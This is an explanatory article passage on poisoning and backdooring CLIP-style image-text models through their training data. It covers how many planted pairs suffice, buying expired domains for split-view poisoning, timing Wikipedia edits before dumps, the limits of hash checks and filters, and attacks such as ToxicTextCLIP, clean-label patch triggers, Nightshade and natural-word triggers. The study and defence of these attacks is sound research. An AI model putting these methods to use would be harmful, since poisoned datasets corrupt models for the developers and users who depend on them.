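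These language-model results are only indirect evidence about CLIP, which is trained on image-text pairs with a different loss. In a more direct test, Yao and colleagues kept the poisoning rate fixed and enlarged the dataset, so the number of planted pairs grew with it. The attack's success rose quickly once there were enough planted pairs and then levelled off, so it did not depend only on their share of the dataset.

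Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They made planted pairs 0.24 percent of a full dataset, of half of it and of a quarter of it, and found no relation between dataset size and attack success. But even the quarter would have contained about 350 planted pairs, which may already have been enough for success to level off.

Other results suggest that no fixed number of planted pairs works for every dataset. The 75-pair backdoor weakened as the CC3M training set grew beyond a million pairs. Fifteen planted pairs in 15 million did no better than three in 3 million, although that comparison is weak because it used few models and different datasets. Yao and colleagues needed more planted pairs for their backdoors on YFCC than on CC3M, and suggest that a noisier dataset makes false associations harder to learn.

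The results suggest that an attack needs a minimum number of planted pairs, which depends on the attack, the model and the noise in the data, and grows much more slowly than the dataset, if at all. The evidence for this is good for datasets of up to a few million pairs. Extending it to billions of pairs is an extrapolation, supported by results from language models and one experiment on LAION-400M.

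The number of planted pairs a filter leaves in the dataset is a better measure of the remaining danger than the percentage it removes. If 300 planted pairs all target the same photograph and a filter removes 99 percent of them, the attack could still succeed 40 percent of the time with the three that remain.

### One pass instead of thirty

One objection to these small numbers is that the models were trained on every planted pair many times. Three pairs over 30 passes amount to 90 presentations, and the 1,000 images in LAION-400M amount to 32,000. A developer with 10 billion pairs might make only one or two passes, so each planted pair would have far fewer chances to affect the model.

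Shorter training does not remove the threat. Yao and colleagues reached 50 percent success after two passes, by which point the model had seen each target photograph about 70 times, because each had 35 planted captions. Carlini and Terzis used a similar number of presentations, 90, for their 40 percent result, though Yao and colleagues had a smaller dataset and captions generated for the purpose. Yang and colleagues' attack also worked after one or two passes, but they started from a trained CLIP model that could already recognise the objects involved.

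The best evidence about training on each poisoned example only once comes from the language models. Souly and colleagues scattered the 250 documents at random through the training text, and their token counts imply that the models trained on each document about once. But a document gives a model much more to learn from than an image-text pair does. Each document contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, and a language model learns from predicting every token, while a contrastive model learns only one match in each direction from a pair.

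A single pass also gives the model more time to forget planted pairs, because some may appear only near the beginning of training. With repeated passes, every pair appears again in the final pass. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples.

None of these experiments trained a contrastive model from scratch in a single pass over billions of pairs. If planting a new pair has about the same effect as repeating an old one, an attacker would need roughly 90 pairs instead of three to target one image in CC3M with single-pass training, and roughly 9,000 instead of 300 for the backdoor. In LAION-400M, the attacker would need roughly 32,000 images instead of 1,000, or 0.008 percent of the dataset.

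The objection therefore has some merit, since one pass could multiply the number of planted pairs needed by about 30. A backdoor in a dataset the size of CC3M would then require poisoning 0.3 percent of the data, which is a serious obstacle. The targeted attack on LAION-400M would still require poisoning fewer than one pair in 10,000.

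## How planted pairs get into a dataset

A real attacker first has to get the planted pairs into the training set. One way is to publish pairs and hope that a crawler collects them. Another is to edit a public page just before someone makes a scheduled copy of it. A third is to take over a web address that a dataset already lists and change the image it serves.

### Posting and hoping

An attacker who publishes a picture with alt-text cannot control whether the pair enters a dataset. A crawler has to visit the page, and the pair has to pass the dataset builder's filters.

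Those filters vary widely in strictness. CC3M accepted only about one candidate in 1,700. CommonPool, the collection from which DataComp users select their training data, is far easier to enter. Its builders downloaded 16.8 billion samples and kept 12.8 billion after removing toxic content and images that overlap with test sets, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). The documentation for *img2dataset*, a program for downloading such datasets, lists 1.4 billion pairs for DataComp-1B, a filtered subset, which is one in twelve of the samples downloaded. The rates for CC3M and DataComp are measured from different starting points, and neither includes the chance that a crawler finds the page.

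The most complete measurement of this route concerns text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's website would end up in a language model's training data. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short planted questions and answers. The planted text survived conversion from web page to plain text 71.9 percent of the time, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the filters of a current open dataset. The chance of getting from a random page into the training data is the product of the three:

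$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' language-model experiments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but they posted nothing on live sites. Their estimate also assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, although some sites would require an account or delete the spam. They ruled out online advertisements because the crawler's software does not extract ad text.

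The 0.13 percent figure does not apply to image-text datasets, where a planted comment is useless unless the site also accepts a picture with a description. Attackers would probably do better with their own websites, or with platforms that let users write alt-text, but the odds for those could be much higher or lower.

### Editing a page before a scheduled copy

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and instead publishes complete copies, known as dumps, twice a month. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a dump permanently preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues showed that the time of copying can be predicted, in most cases to within about half an hour. An attacker could therefore make a malicious edit shortly before the article is copied, so that the edit enters the dump before anyone reverses it.

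"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" used 18 months of edit records to estimate how often malicious edits could get into a Wikipedia dump before being reverted. The estimate was 6.5 percent of English articles, with a median of 8.2 percent for the other languages studied. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. To make such attacks harder, Wikipedia could copy articles into the dump in random order, or hold each dump for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The second measure would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50 to 90 percent.

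This route mainly threatens language models, many of which train on Wikipedia text. CC3M and similar datasets have a different weakness, because their users download the images from the original websites.

### Taking over a listed link

The image at a web address can change from one year to the next. Google's software may have found a photograph of a beach at some address in 2018, while someone who downloads from the same address today gets a picture of a car, paired with the beach caption. Carlini and colleagues call the deliberate use of such changes "split-view poisoning" because the maintainer and the user see different versions of the same dataset.

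Mismatched pairs also get into datasets by accident. Huang and colleagues found pictures that read "this image is no longer available" among the strangest images in their copy of CC3M, still paired with the captions of the photographs they had replaced.

An attacker can plant pairs in a published dataset by buying expired domains. Owners rent domain names and lose them if they stop paying. Anyone can then register the name and decide what every image address on it will serve. The dataset's filters don't screen the new images because they ran before the list was published. A pair that had a one-in-1,700 chance of entering CC3M through normal collection will reach everyone who downloads the listed images while the attacker owns the domain, unless they check the files.

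To find out how many images an attacker could replace by buying expired domains, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which tend to be expensive and slow to buy.

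In CC3M, 1.04 percent of the images were on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.08 percent of the dataset. Controlling 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000, would have cost about $60 a year at 2023 prices. The last column of the table gives the $1,000 shares as numbers of images.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Obtainable for $1,000 | Downloads a month | Images for $1,000 |
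|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 | about 2,700 |
| CC12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | not given | about 15,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 | about 230,000 |

For the same money, an attacker can buy a larger share of CC3M than of LAION-2B-en. But if an attack depends mostly on the number of planted pairs, as the evidence so far suggests, the larger lists are better value because that money buys many times more images.

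New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day $1,000 would already have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1 percent of it. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed in that time.

In a small dataset, having to use the existing captions is a serious limitation. For their LAION-400M attack, Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 suitable captions for each of ten target categories on domains that cost under $1,000 altogether. CC3M offers much less choice, with only 456 occurrences of the word "jellyfish", for example. If those captions were spread evenly across domains, about five of their images would have been on expired domains, not all of which would have been for sale. An attacker might just be able to get three suitable captions, the number Carlini and Terzis used for their 40 percent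 result. A backdoor that needs 300 would be possible only for subjects that appear in roughly one caption in a hundred or more.

### Who downloads the lists

The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, and many researchers reuse old copies. To measure how many people still download the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, starting in August 2022. They returned "not found" to every image request, so nobody received a planted image.

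They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 percent of a dataset's images on their domains, and if at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. These rules exclude ordinary web crawlers, but they also miss anyone who spreads a download over several machines. CC3M had at least 29 downloads a month, more than any of the other datasets, although it was already four years old. Over six months, an attacker in their position could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across all the datasets.

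The lists with billions of images had fewer complete downloads because people tend to download only subsets of them. Those subsets may not include the attacker's images, so the figures in the table overstate what a purchase would achieve against those users.

### Hashes and their price

The standard remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, and for a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. The maintainer computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each original image $x_i$ and publishes it with the link and caption. A user who downloads an image $x_i'$ from that link computes $H(x_i')$ and discards the image if the codes differ.

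Checking each download against a hash of the original image stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards every image that has changed for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and compared them with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those, a third of the dataset, matched the originals. Websites routinely compress, crop or resize their pictures, and some upload sharper versions.

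The committee that accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first published the attack. To explain why, they cited LAION-400M, whose makers added hashes after the group warned them but left them optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

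A perceptual hash gives similar images the same or nearly the same code, so a photograph still passes after its website compresses it. COYO-700M comes with hashes of this type. They handle harmless changes well, but they can't stop an attacker, who can adjust a planted picture until its code matches that of the original. A cryptographic hash resists this because similar inputs give unrelated codes, so an attacker can't approach a match through small adjustments. A perceptual hash has to tolerate small differences to be useful, and the attacker exploits that tolerance. It may also let through a small trigger patch on an otherwise unchanged photograph, without any adjustment.

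Even a perfect hash shows only that an image has not changed since the hash was computed. Hashes therefore don't protect against an attacker who posts planted pairs and hopes a crawler collects them. If an attacker posted a pair in 2017 and Google's crawler collected it, the planted image would match its hash. Hashes also miss images that were swapped after the list was made but before the hashes were computed. Nobody had saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably describe a later download, including any images an attacker had swapped in by then.

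Carlini and colleagues offer only a partial defense against material that was malicious from the start. They suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, which would force the attacker to plant it on many sites. This rule would presumably also delete many legitimate pairs that appear only once.

### How the lists reach users now

CC3M is still a list of links. Neither Google's download page, as of March 2025, nor the repository of Sharma and colleagues, as of November 2025, mentioned hashes. Carlini and colleagues keep a public backup of hashes for CC3M, but a user who follows the official instructions would probably never find it. CC12M is better documented. Changpinyo and colleagues link to a separate file of hashes, which they credit to Nicholas Carlini. They also explain that Google does not distribute the images because it does not own them and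 cannot legally supply them.

Published hashes help only if the downloading software checks them. Two older datasets of faces, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one per dataset could verify them. For larger datasets, most people use *img2dataset*, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added a verification option to it, but as of October 2026 the option is off by default. Without it, the program computes and saves a SHA-256 hash for each file but doesn't compare it with the published one. Its documentation recommends the check to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are still good.

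The sizes of recent CC3M copies suggest that researchers rarely ask for the check. Huang and colleagues obtained 2.3 million pairs. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) used a copy with 1,666,040, about half the original dataset, and attributes the shortfall to dead links. Only 1.1 million images still matched their 2018 hashes in 2023, so neither copy can have been checked against them.

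Downloaded copies are smaller partly because *img2dataset* by default skips images whose site owners have opted out of AI training and gives up on slow servers after ten seconds. Even so, links clearly die over time. The missing images are harmless in themselves, but a domain that has stopped responding may soon be for sale, and an attacker could buy it.

Larger recent collections work the same way. CommonPool's users have to download the images from the web, and *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) warns that this exposes them to poisoning. In CommonPool's smallest version, 9.8 million of 12.8 million links still worked. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a much larger crawl of DataComp links. By April 2026 it had tried 372 million addresses and received a file from 76.1 percent of them, so about a quarter of the links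 had failed within three years of CommonPool's release. Only 39.6 percent of the addresses yielded an image that passed the project's size and quality checks.

LAION, the organisation behind LAION-400M and LAION-5B, publishes datasets that contain captions and links but no images, according to its *Questions, answered*. This includes Re-LAION-5B, which LAION released to replace LAION-5B after removing links to suspected child-abuse material. The entries also include a hash of each image file, according to Heise's news report *RE-LAION-5B*. One English-language part of the dataset was downloaded 1,781 times in one month in spring 2026 from LAION's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. These are downloads of the list, and each user then decides whether to fetch the images and with what settings.

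Some smaller projects take precautions. *CHICO* (2026), a research dataset built from European museum and library records, provides a checksum for every image link so users can verify the images they download.

### What a stored copy changes

Split-view poisoning is impossible if the maintainer stores the images and everyone downloads the same files. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, and one reason it gives is that other people can change the image behind an open-web link. It can host the images because they are all believed to be in the public domain, unlike most of the images in CC3M, which have copyright owners.

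Unofficial copies of CC3M exist anyway. Char and colleagues chose versions archived on Hugging Face in 2021 to avoid dead links, which gave them 2.9 million pairs instead of the 1.7 million from a recent download. Another copy on the same site was downloaded on 22 December 2021 and has 2,905,954 training pairs, according to its *Dataset Card for Conceptual Captions (CC3M)*. Buying a lapsed domain today cannot affect either copy.

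The user now has to trust whoever made the copy. That person may have downloaded planted images without noticing, and everyone who uses the copy then gets them. A dishonest uploader could alter any number of pairs, including the captions, which a buyer of domains cannot do. The original hashes are of limited help because the copy from December 2021 contains reduced versions of all the larger pictures, and these no longer match the hashes of the original files. Users know almost nothing about some of the people who upload copies. For example, *cc3m-wds* is a copy of CC3M images and captions uploaded by an individual Hugging Face user, chaocq.

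A stored copy has the advantage for a defender that it stays the same, so a search for planted pairs has to succeed only once, whereas a list of links can deliver different content with every download. Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs of what maintainers distribute, similar to the logs that browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates. A log would expose a maintainer who gave different lists to different people, but could not show whether the lists contained planted pairs.

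### Evidence of poisoning in practice

Criminals have bought expired domains to spread malware and take over email accounts. In a 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had also used them to poison an image-text dataset. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

Comparing the current CC3M images with the originals by visual similarity turned up only one suspicious domain among those with more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. Comparing exact hashes flagged two more domains, but their original owners had let the registrations lapse and then renewed them, and the images had only been recompressed.

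LAION-400M was harder to search. The original files no longer existed, so the researchers compared CLIP embeddings and treated any similarity below 0.99 as a change. By that standard, 175 million images had changed by April 2022 and 183 million by August. The small increase suggests that many of the differences came from how software had processed the images rather than from changes on the web. Of the 5.6 million domains, 4.2 million hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

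These results make it unlikely that anyone had carried out a large attack through bought domains by then, but they are much weaker evidence against a small one. Three planted pairs can be enough in CC3M, and the search would have missed an attacker who spread them over domains with ten images or fewer. In LAION-400M, the sample covered only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed images. The search also could not detect pairs that an attacker had posted before the datasets came out.

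By 2026 there was clear evidence of organised poisoning, but it involved text and computer code. Poison Fountain is a service that feeds AI crawlers material that reads normally but contains deliberate errors. Other opponents of AI run "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of Poison Fountain and two tarpits into public training data. They found 564 distinct documents from these three sources in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a widely available dataset for language models.

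Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5 percent of the code samples from Poison Fountain, yet 93.6 percent of the samples passed a standard set of code filters, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. The filters check format but not whether the code is correct.

The 564 documents probably didn't change any model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250, but all of theirs taught the same response, while the mistakes in these documents were unrelated and would mostly cancel out. The finding matters more because it shows that material from a deliberate campaign can get through the crawl and into a published dataset.

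Images are part of this conflict mostly because artists want to protect their work. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 actions against AI in Reddit posts. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, more than half of the actions targeted crawling or training data, mainly through image cloaking, which means altering a picture before posting it so that models learn less from it. Only 4.6 percent involved data poisoning. The best-known tool for poisoning images is Nightshade, which artists can apply to their own pictures to mislead image generators. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days, which shows that many are willing to try it, but not that their pictures entered a training set or affected a model. Zhang and colleagues traced only text and code, so the number of deliberately altered images in datasets such as CommonPool is still unknown.

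## Telling planted pairs from ordinary caption errors

Planted pairs in CC3M are hard to separate from ordinary caption errors because many honest pairs are mismatched, planted pairs are very rare, nobody can read millions of captions, and some planted pairs have captions that fit their images. The first two problems matter less than they seem to, because a developer can delete a suspicious pair without proving that anyone planted it. Planted pairs with fitting captions are a more serious problem, since a developer may never suspect them.

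### How many honest pairs are mismatched

Papers on noisy image-text data often state that 3 to 20 percent of CC3M's pairs are mismatched. *PCSR* (2025) calls this range a noise rate, while *ReCon* (2025) applies it to pairs that are "mismatched or weakly-matched". Both papers propose ways to train on noisy data.

The range goes back at least to *Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-modal Matching* (Huang, Niu and colleagues, 2021), which cites the CC3M paper by Sharma and colleagues but doesn't explain the calculation. The CC3M paper contains no such range, but it does report how many of three raters approved each of 4,000 sampled captions. Subtracting its approval rates from 100 percent shows that 3.1 percent of the captions got no approvals, 9.7 percent failed to win a majority, and 21.5 percent were rejected by at least one rater. Someone probably took the range from the lowest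 and highest of these figures, which are roughly 3 and 20 percent.

If that is the origin, the range is wide because the raters disagreed about 18.4 percent of the captions. A larger sample would hardly narrow it, since a sample of 4,000 already estimates the 9.7 percent figure to within about one percentage point.

Sharma and colleagues asked raters for a common-sense verdict of good or bad, so some rejected captions may fit their images but read badly. On the other hand, the ratings date from 2018 and don't reflect images that have changed since, such as those replaced by "no longer available" placeholders in recent downloads. The range, which corresponds to between 100,000 and 700,000 pairs, is therefore a rough guide at best.

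Huang, Niu and colleagues published some of the mismatches that their method found in a sample of 150,000 CC3M pairs. Captions such as "take a look at this !" and "share some with your friends !" have nothing to do with their pictures. The caption "family walking on a beach" fits its picture poorly apart from the beach. A planted pair, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about basketball, would not stand out among these errors.

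Neural networks tend to learn well-matched pairs first, so mismatched pairs have a higher loss early in training. One method for finding mismatched pairs uses this difference to split the dataset into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, then gives each pair in the high-loss group a score from 0 (mismatched) to 1 (matched). In a test where researchers shuffled a fifth of the hand-written captions, most mismatched pairs in that group scored below 0.5 and most matched ones scored above 0.3. The scores overlapped even though random shuffling produces unusually obvious mismatches. The method also cannot distinguish planted mismatches from accidental ones, because it was designed to find both.

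### Three hundred among 3.3 million

Suppose a dataset of 3.3 million pairs contains 300 planted ones, and a test catches 95 percent of the planted pairs but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The test catches 285 planted pairs and misses 15. It also flags 32,997 of the 3,299,700 other pairs. Only 0.86 percent of the 33,282 flagged pairs are planted.

The same effect makes screening for rare diseases difficult. If $r$ is the poisoning rate, $t$ the share of planted pairs that the test catches and $f$ the share of honest pairs that it wrongly flags, the planted share of the flagged pairs is

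$$\frac{rt}{rt+(1-r)f}$$

When $r$ is tiny, this is close to $rt/f$. Raising $t$ from 95 to 100 percent barely helps, while halving $f$ nearly doubles the planted share of flagged pairs. For half of the flagged pairs to be planted, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 11,600 of the pairs that weren't planted.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic for a test that looks only for mismatches. However the raters' verdicts are interpreted, more than 1 percent of ordinary pairs are mismatched, so even a perfect mismatch detector would flag more of them than the test in the example does. The table compares the two tests, assuming that all 300 planted pairs have the wrong caption and that a person needs ten seconds to check each pair.

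| Pairs to check | Honest pairs | Planted pairs | Planted share | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 3,299,700 | 300 | 0.009% | 9,170 |
| All mismatches, if 21.5% of honest pairs are mismatched | 709,000 | 300 | 0.04% | 1,970 |
| All mismatches, if 9.7% are | 320,000 | 300 | 0.09% | 890 |
| All mismatches, if 3.1% are | 102,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 285 |
| Pairs flagged by the test in the example | 33,000 | 285 | 0.9% | 92 |

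### What a human check could achieve

A reasonable guess is that a person needs ten seconds to check a picture and a caption of about ten words. At that speed, reading all of CC3M would take one person about four and a half years of full-time work. A research group would not attempt this, though a large company could afford it. The claim that nobody can read all the captions is much stronger for DataComp, whose 12.8 billion pairs would take nearly 18,000 working years. Even a 1 percent sample would take about 180 years.

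A reviewer would need a little over two working weeks to check the 33,000 flagged pairs in the example. Recognising the planted pairs would be harder, because a wrong caption on one picture is no evidence of intent, and the reviewer would see more than a hundred other pairs for each planted one.

Planted pairs are easier to recognise as a group. One photograph might appear under 30 captions about basketball, or the same small patch might appear on hundreds of unrelated pictures. A reviewer who looks at similar pairs side by side has a better chance of spotting them than one who judges each pair alone. Huang and colleagues found the accidental birthday-cake backdoor in CC3M by looking through the images their detector ranked as most unusual and noticing how often the same cake appeared. But that backdoor involved 798 pairs, and a group of only three planted pairs would be hard to notice.

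### Deleting pairs without proof

A developer could delete all 33,282 flagged pairs without inspecting them to find out which were planted. This would remove about 1 percent of the dataset. When Google built CC3M, it rejected more than 99 percent of its candidates without needing evidence of bad intent.

There is good evidence that deleting pairs on this scale does little harm. Huang and colleagues removed the most unusual 10 percent of pairs from poisoned copies of CC3M and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on ordinary images from ImageNet and other test datasets hardly changed. They attribute this to the noise in CC3M, which makes planted pairs hard to identify but also means that many of the deleted pairs were of little use anyway.

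The low planted share among flagged pairs then matters much less, and the 15 missed pairs become the main concern. If the attacker wanted a backdoor, 15 pairs are probably too few, because even 75 produced a weaker one in a dataset of this size. If all 300 pairs targeted a single photograph, 15 could easily be enough.

If an attacker planted only three pairs and the test caught each one independently, it would catch all three 86 percent of the time. But three copies of one photograph resemble each other, so the test would tend to catch all of them or none.

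Deleting flagged pairs has a drawback that standard benchmarks may not show. A test for unusual pairs is also likely to flag legitimate pairs about unusual subjects. Without them, a model could become much worse on images of jellyfish, for example, with no visible drop in its average accuracy.

Because planted pairs are so rare, it is also hard to measure how well a test catches them. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers label a small random sample by hand and use it to decide how mismatched a pair must be before they remove it. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would have only a 9 percent chance of containing even one planted pair. Developers could use the sample to estimate how many honest pairs a given threshold removes, but not how many planted pairs it misses. Researchers can only measure a catch rate such as 95 percent by planting pairs themselves, and a real attacker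 may use a kind of pair that they did not try.

Deleting flagged pairs without proving they were planted therefore deals well with ordinary caption noise and the rarity of planted pairs, as long as the test flags the planted ones. A test that compares text with image is less likely to flag a planted pair if its text fits the image well.

### Swapped captions

The simplest planted pair joins an image of one thing to a caption about another. Yang and colleagues used a public CLIP model to measure the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the image and text embeddings of planted and unpoisoned pairs. The distances centred on 0.85 for planted pairs and 0.75 for unpoisoned ones. Removing every pair above 0.80 was enough to defeat their attack.

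The gap would probably be less useful in CC3M. Yang and colleagues measured it on a small fine-tuning set with carefully written captions, so it had few accidental mismatches. Most of CC3M's accidental mismatches would presumably lie near the planted pairs, at around 0.85. A developer could still delete every pair beyond a threshold, but would have to remove far more unpoisoned pairs to get the same protection.

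Google's original check of caption words against images would have stopped many swapped captions, but not those an attacker creates by taking over a web address listed in the dataset.

### ToxicTextCLIP's fluent captions

Yao and colleagues' *ToxicTextCLIP* refines the swap. Captions copied from a dataset often contain details that have little to do with the attacker's target, and these weaken the association the attacker wants. A caption about a boat, for example, may mostly describe the beach behind it. Many subjects also have too few captions to copy. In a collection of a million pairs, Yao and colleagues found that more than half of ImageNet's categories had fewer than 30 captions.

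ToxicTextCLIP addresses these problems with two components. A selector ranks existing captions by how well their incidental details suit the target category, so a boat caption that mentions a harbour would presumably rank above one that mentions a car park. A text generator then produces more captions of the same kind, and a final step keeps those that differ most from each other. The two components run repeatedly, and the new captions join the pool for the next round.

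In the test of targeted poisoning, 24 photographs each received 35 planted captions. The attack succeeded on 23 of them (about 96 percent), compared with 15 for an earlier method that reused existing captions. Removing either the selector or the generator lowered the success rate to between 83 and 88 percent.

In ToxicTextCLIP's best backdoor result, a picture of a boat came up first in 98.68 percent of searches containing the trigger, a short, one-sentence request for high-quality results. With randomly chosen captions instead of ToxicTextCLIP's, the share was 64.41 percent. On the noisier YFCC dataset, the targeted attack worked on 22 of 24 photographs and the backdoor worked in 79.10 percent of searches.

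The planted captions read better than the ordinary ones. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily, and found an average of 409 for the planted captions and 755 for the original web captions. A filter that deletes badly written text would therefore tend to remove ordinary captions first. ONION, an existing defence that flags out-of-place words, detected only about 3 percent of the captions containing the trigger sentence.

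Even so, the captions do not fit their images. A fluent description of a boat is still wrong for a photograph of a dog, and Yao and colleagues recommend checking whether the picture supports the text. The attack also worked, though less well, against several training methods meant to limit the effect of planted pairs.

Repeated images may be another clue. CC3M normally has one caption per image, so a photograph with 35 different captions would stand out to anyone who searched for duplicates. An attacker could presumably crop or recolour the copies so they are harder to match, but the model would still have to encode them similarly for the attack to work.

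### Captions that partly or fully fit

Liang and colleagues plant blended captions, which keep the original description and add words about the target. Because part of the caption still describes the image, image-text similarity should fall less than it would if the whole caption were swapped. Honest captions often mention things outside the picture, such as the occasion or the photographer, so an irrelevant phrase is weak evidence of poisoning. Google's filter would not have caught a blended caption, because one matching word was enough to pass.

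The clean-label backdoor avoids a mismatch between caption and image, because the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target. Huang and colleagues tested it with the patch trigger and the target "banana". With a ResNet-50 image encoder and a poisoning rate of 0.07 percent, or about 1,600 pairs, the backdoor worked on 95 percent of test images. Comparing captions with images reveals almost nothing in this case, so a defender has to look for the patch itself or its effect on the embeddings.

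The clean-label backdoor needs more planted pairs than the ordinary patch backdoor, which uses false captions. On the same encoder, the ordinary backdoor reached 100 percent success at a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, a seventh of the clean-label rate. This is probably because the model can already match the word "banana" to the fruit in a correctly captioned picture, so it gains little by also learning the patch. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the clean-label backdoor worked on only 19 percent of images, even at the higher rate.

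The attacker also needs to control enough suitable images. Only 456 captions in CC3M mention jellyfish, for example, so that subject could not supply 1,600 pairs even if the attacker controlled every one. An attacker could get around this limit by publishing new pairs, but all of them would have to pass the filters.

### Nightshade's altered pixels

Nightshade, the tool that artists use to poison their own pictures, hides the false information in the image instead of the text. It developed from a simpler attack on text-to-image generators. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) first paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats to make a generator draw cats when asked for dogs. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs were enough, but the researchers considered the mismatch too easy to detect.

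Nightshade starts with a picture that fits its caption, such as a photo of a dog captioned as one, and makes small changes to the pixels. A person still sees a dog, but the features a model extracts from the picture resemble those of a cat. A reviewer who compared the picture with its caption would find nothing wrong.

The altered pictures were also more effective. With only 50 of them, an attack on SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, had a high probability of making the generator draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. Shan and colleagues give two reasons why so few are enough:

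- **Most subjects are rare, even in huge datasets.** In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pairs, more than 92 percent of concepts each appear in fewer than 0.04 percent of the captions. The planted pairs only have to outweigh the honest pairs about the same subject and closely related ones, not the whole dataset.
- **Honest pictures of a subject vary a great deal.** Their effects on the model partly cancel out, while an attacker can design the planted pictures to push in one direction.

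The damage spreads to related ideas. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts about dragons. About 250 separate attacks on one model left it unable to draw meaningful images for any prompt. Shan and colleagues proposed using such poisoning to deter companies from ignoring artists' requests not to train on their work.

These numbers don't carry over directly to CLIP, because image generators learn differently. It is also unclear how well Nightshade would evade automatic filters. A CLIP-based filter compares the embeddings of the image and its caption. If the altered pixels also moved the image's CLIP embedding towards cats, the filter would score the pair as a mismatch, even though it would look normal to a human reviewer. If they affected only the generator's features, the pair would pass both checks. The outcome presumably depends on how similar the filter's model is to the one the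 attacker used.

### Ordinary words as triggers

*Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most direct evidence that planted and honest pairs can have the same similarity scores. The attack uses everyday words such as "red" and "flower" as triggers, so ordinary users set off the backdoor whenever they type one.

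The main experiments use a type of search in which the user supplies a picture and a written description of a change, such as a photograph of a dress and a request for the same dress in red. In one training set of 28,225 examples, 116 contained the word "flower". The researchers changed the correct answer for all 116 to a picture of Hello Kitty. After fine-tuning, the model ranked that picture first in 98.6 percent of test searches containing "flower".

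The attack weakened when legitimate uses of the trigger word remained. The table gives the share of searches with the trigger word that returned the Hello Kitty picture in the top five results.

| Change to the training set | Success |
|---|---|
| All 116 examples with "flower" altered | 99.5% |
| 70 of the 116 altered | 73.5% |
| 116 left alone, 70 altered copies of other examples added, with "flower" inserted into their text | 56.6% |
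| 116 left alone, 70 examples with text from a chatbot added | 2.3% |

A data-only attacker is seriously limited because a common word appears in thousands of genuine captions in a web dataset, and the attacker cannot change most of them. Choosing a rarer word would help, but fewer users would type it.

To test whether a filter could remove the planted examples, Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the cosine distances with a public CLIP model, as Yang and colleagues had done for swapped captions. This time the distances for planted and clean examples largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well.

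The overlap was measured on a fashion dataset, a different setup from the one that produced the high success rates in the table. The trigger was the word "tank", presumably as in tank top, and the target image was chosen to match it. A picture of Hello Kitty has no such connection with flowers and would probably be easier to detect. In another test, a flower-like target worked about as well as Hello Kitty, which suggests that an attack can be effective even when its target matches the trigger.

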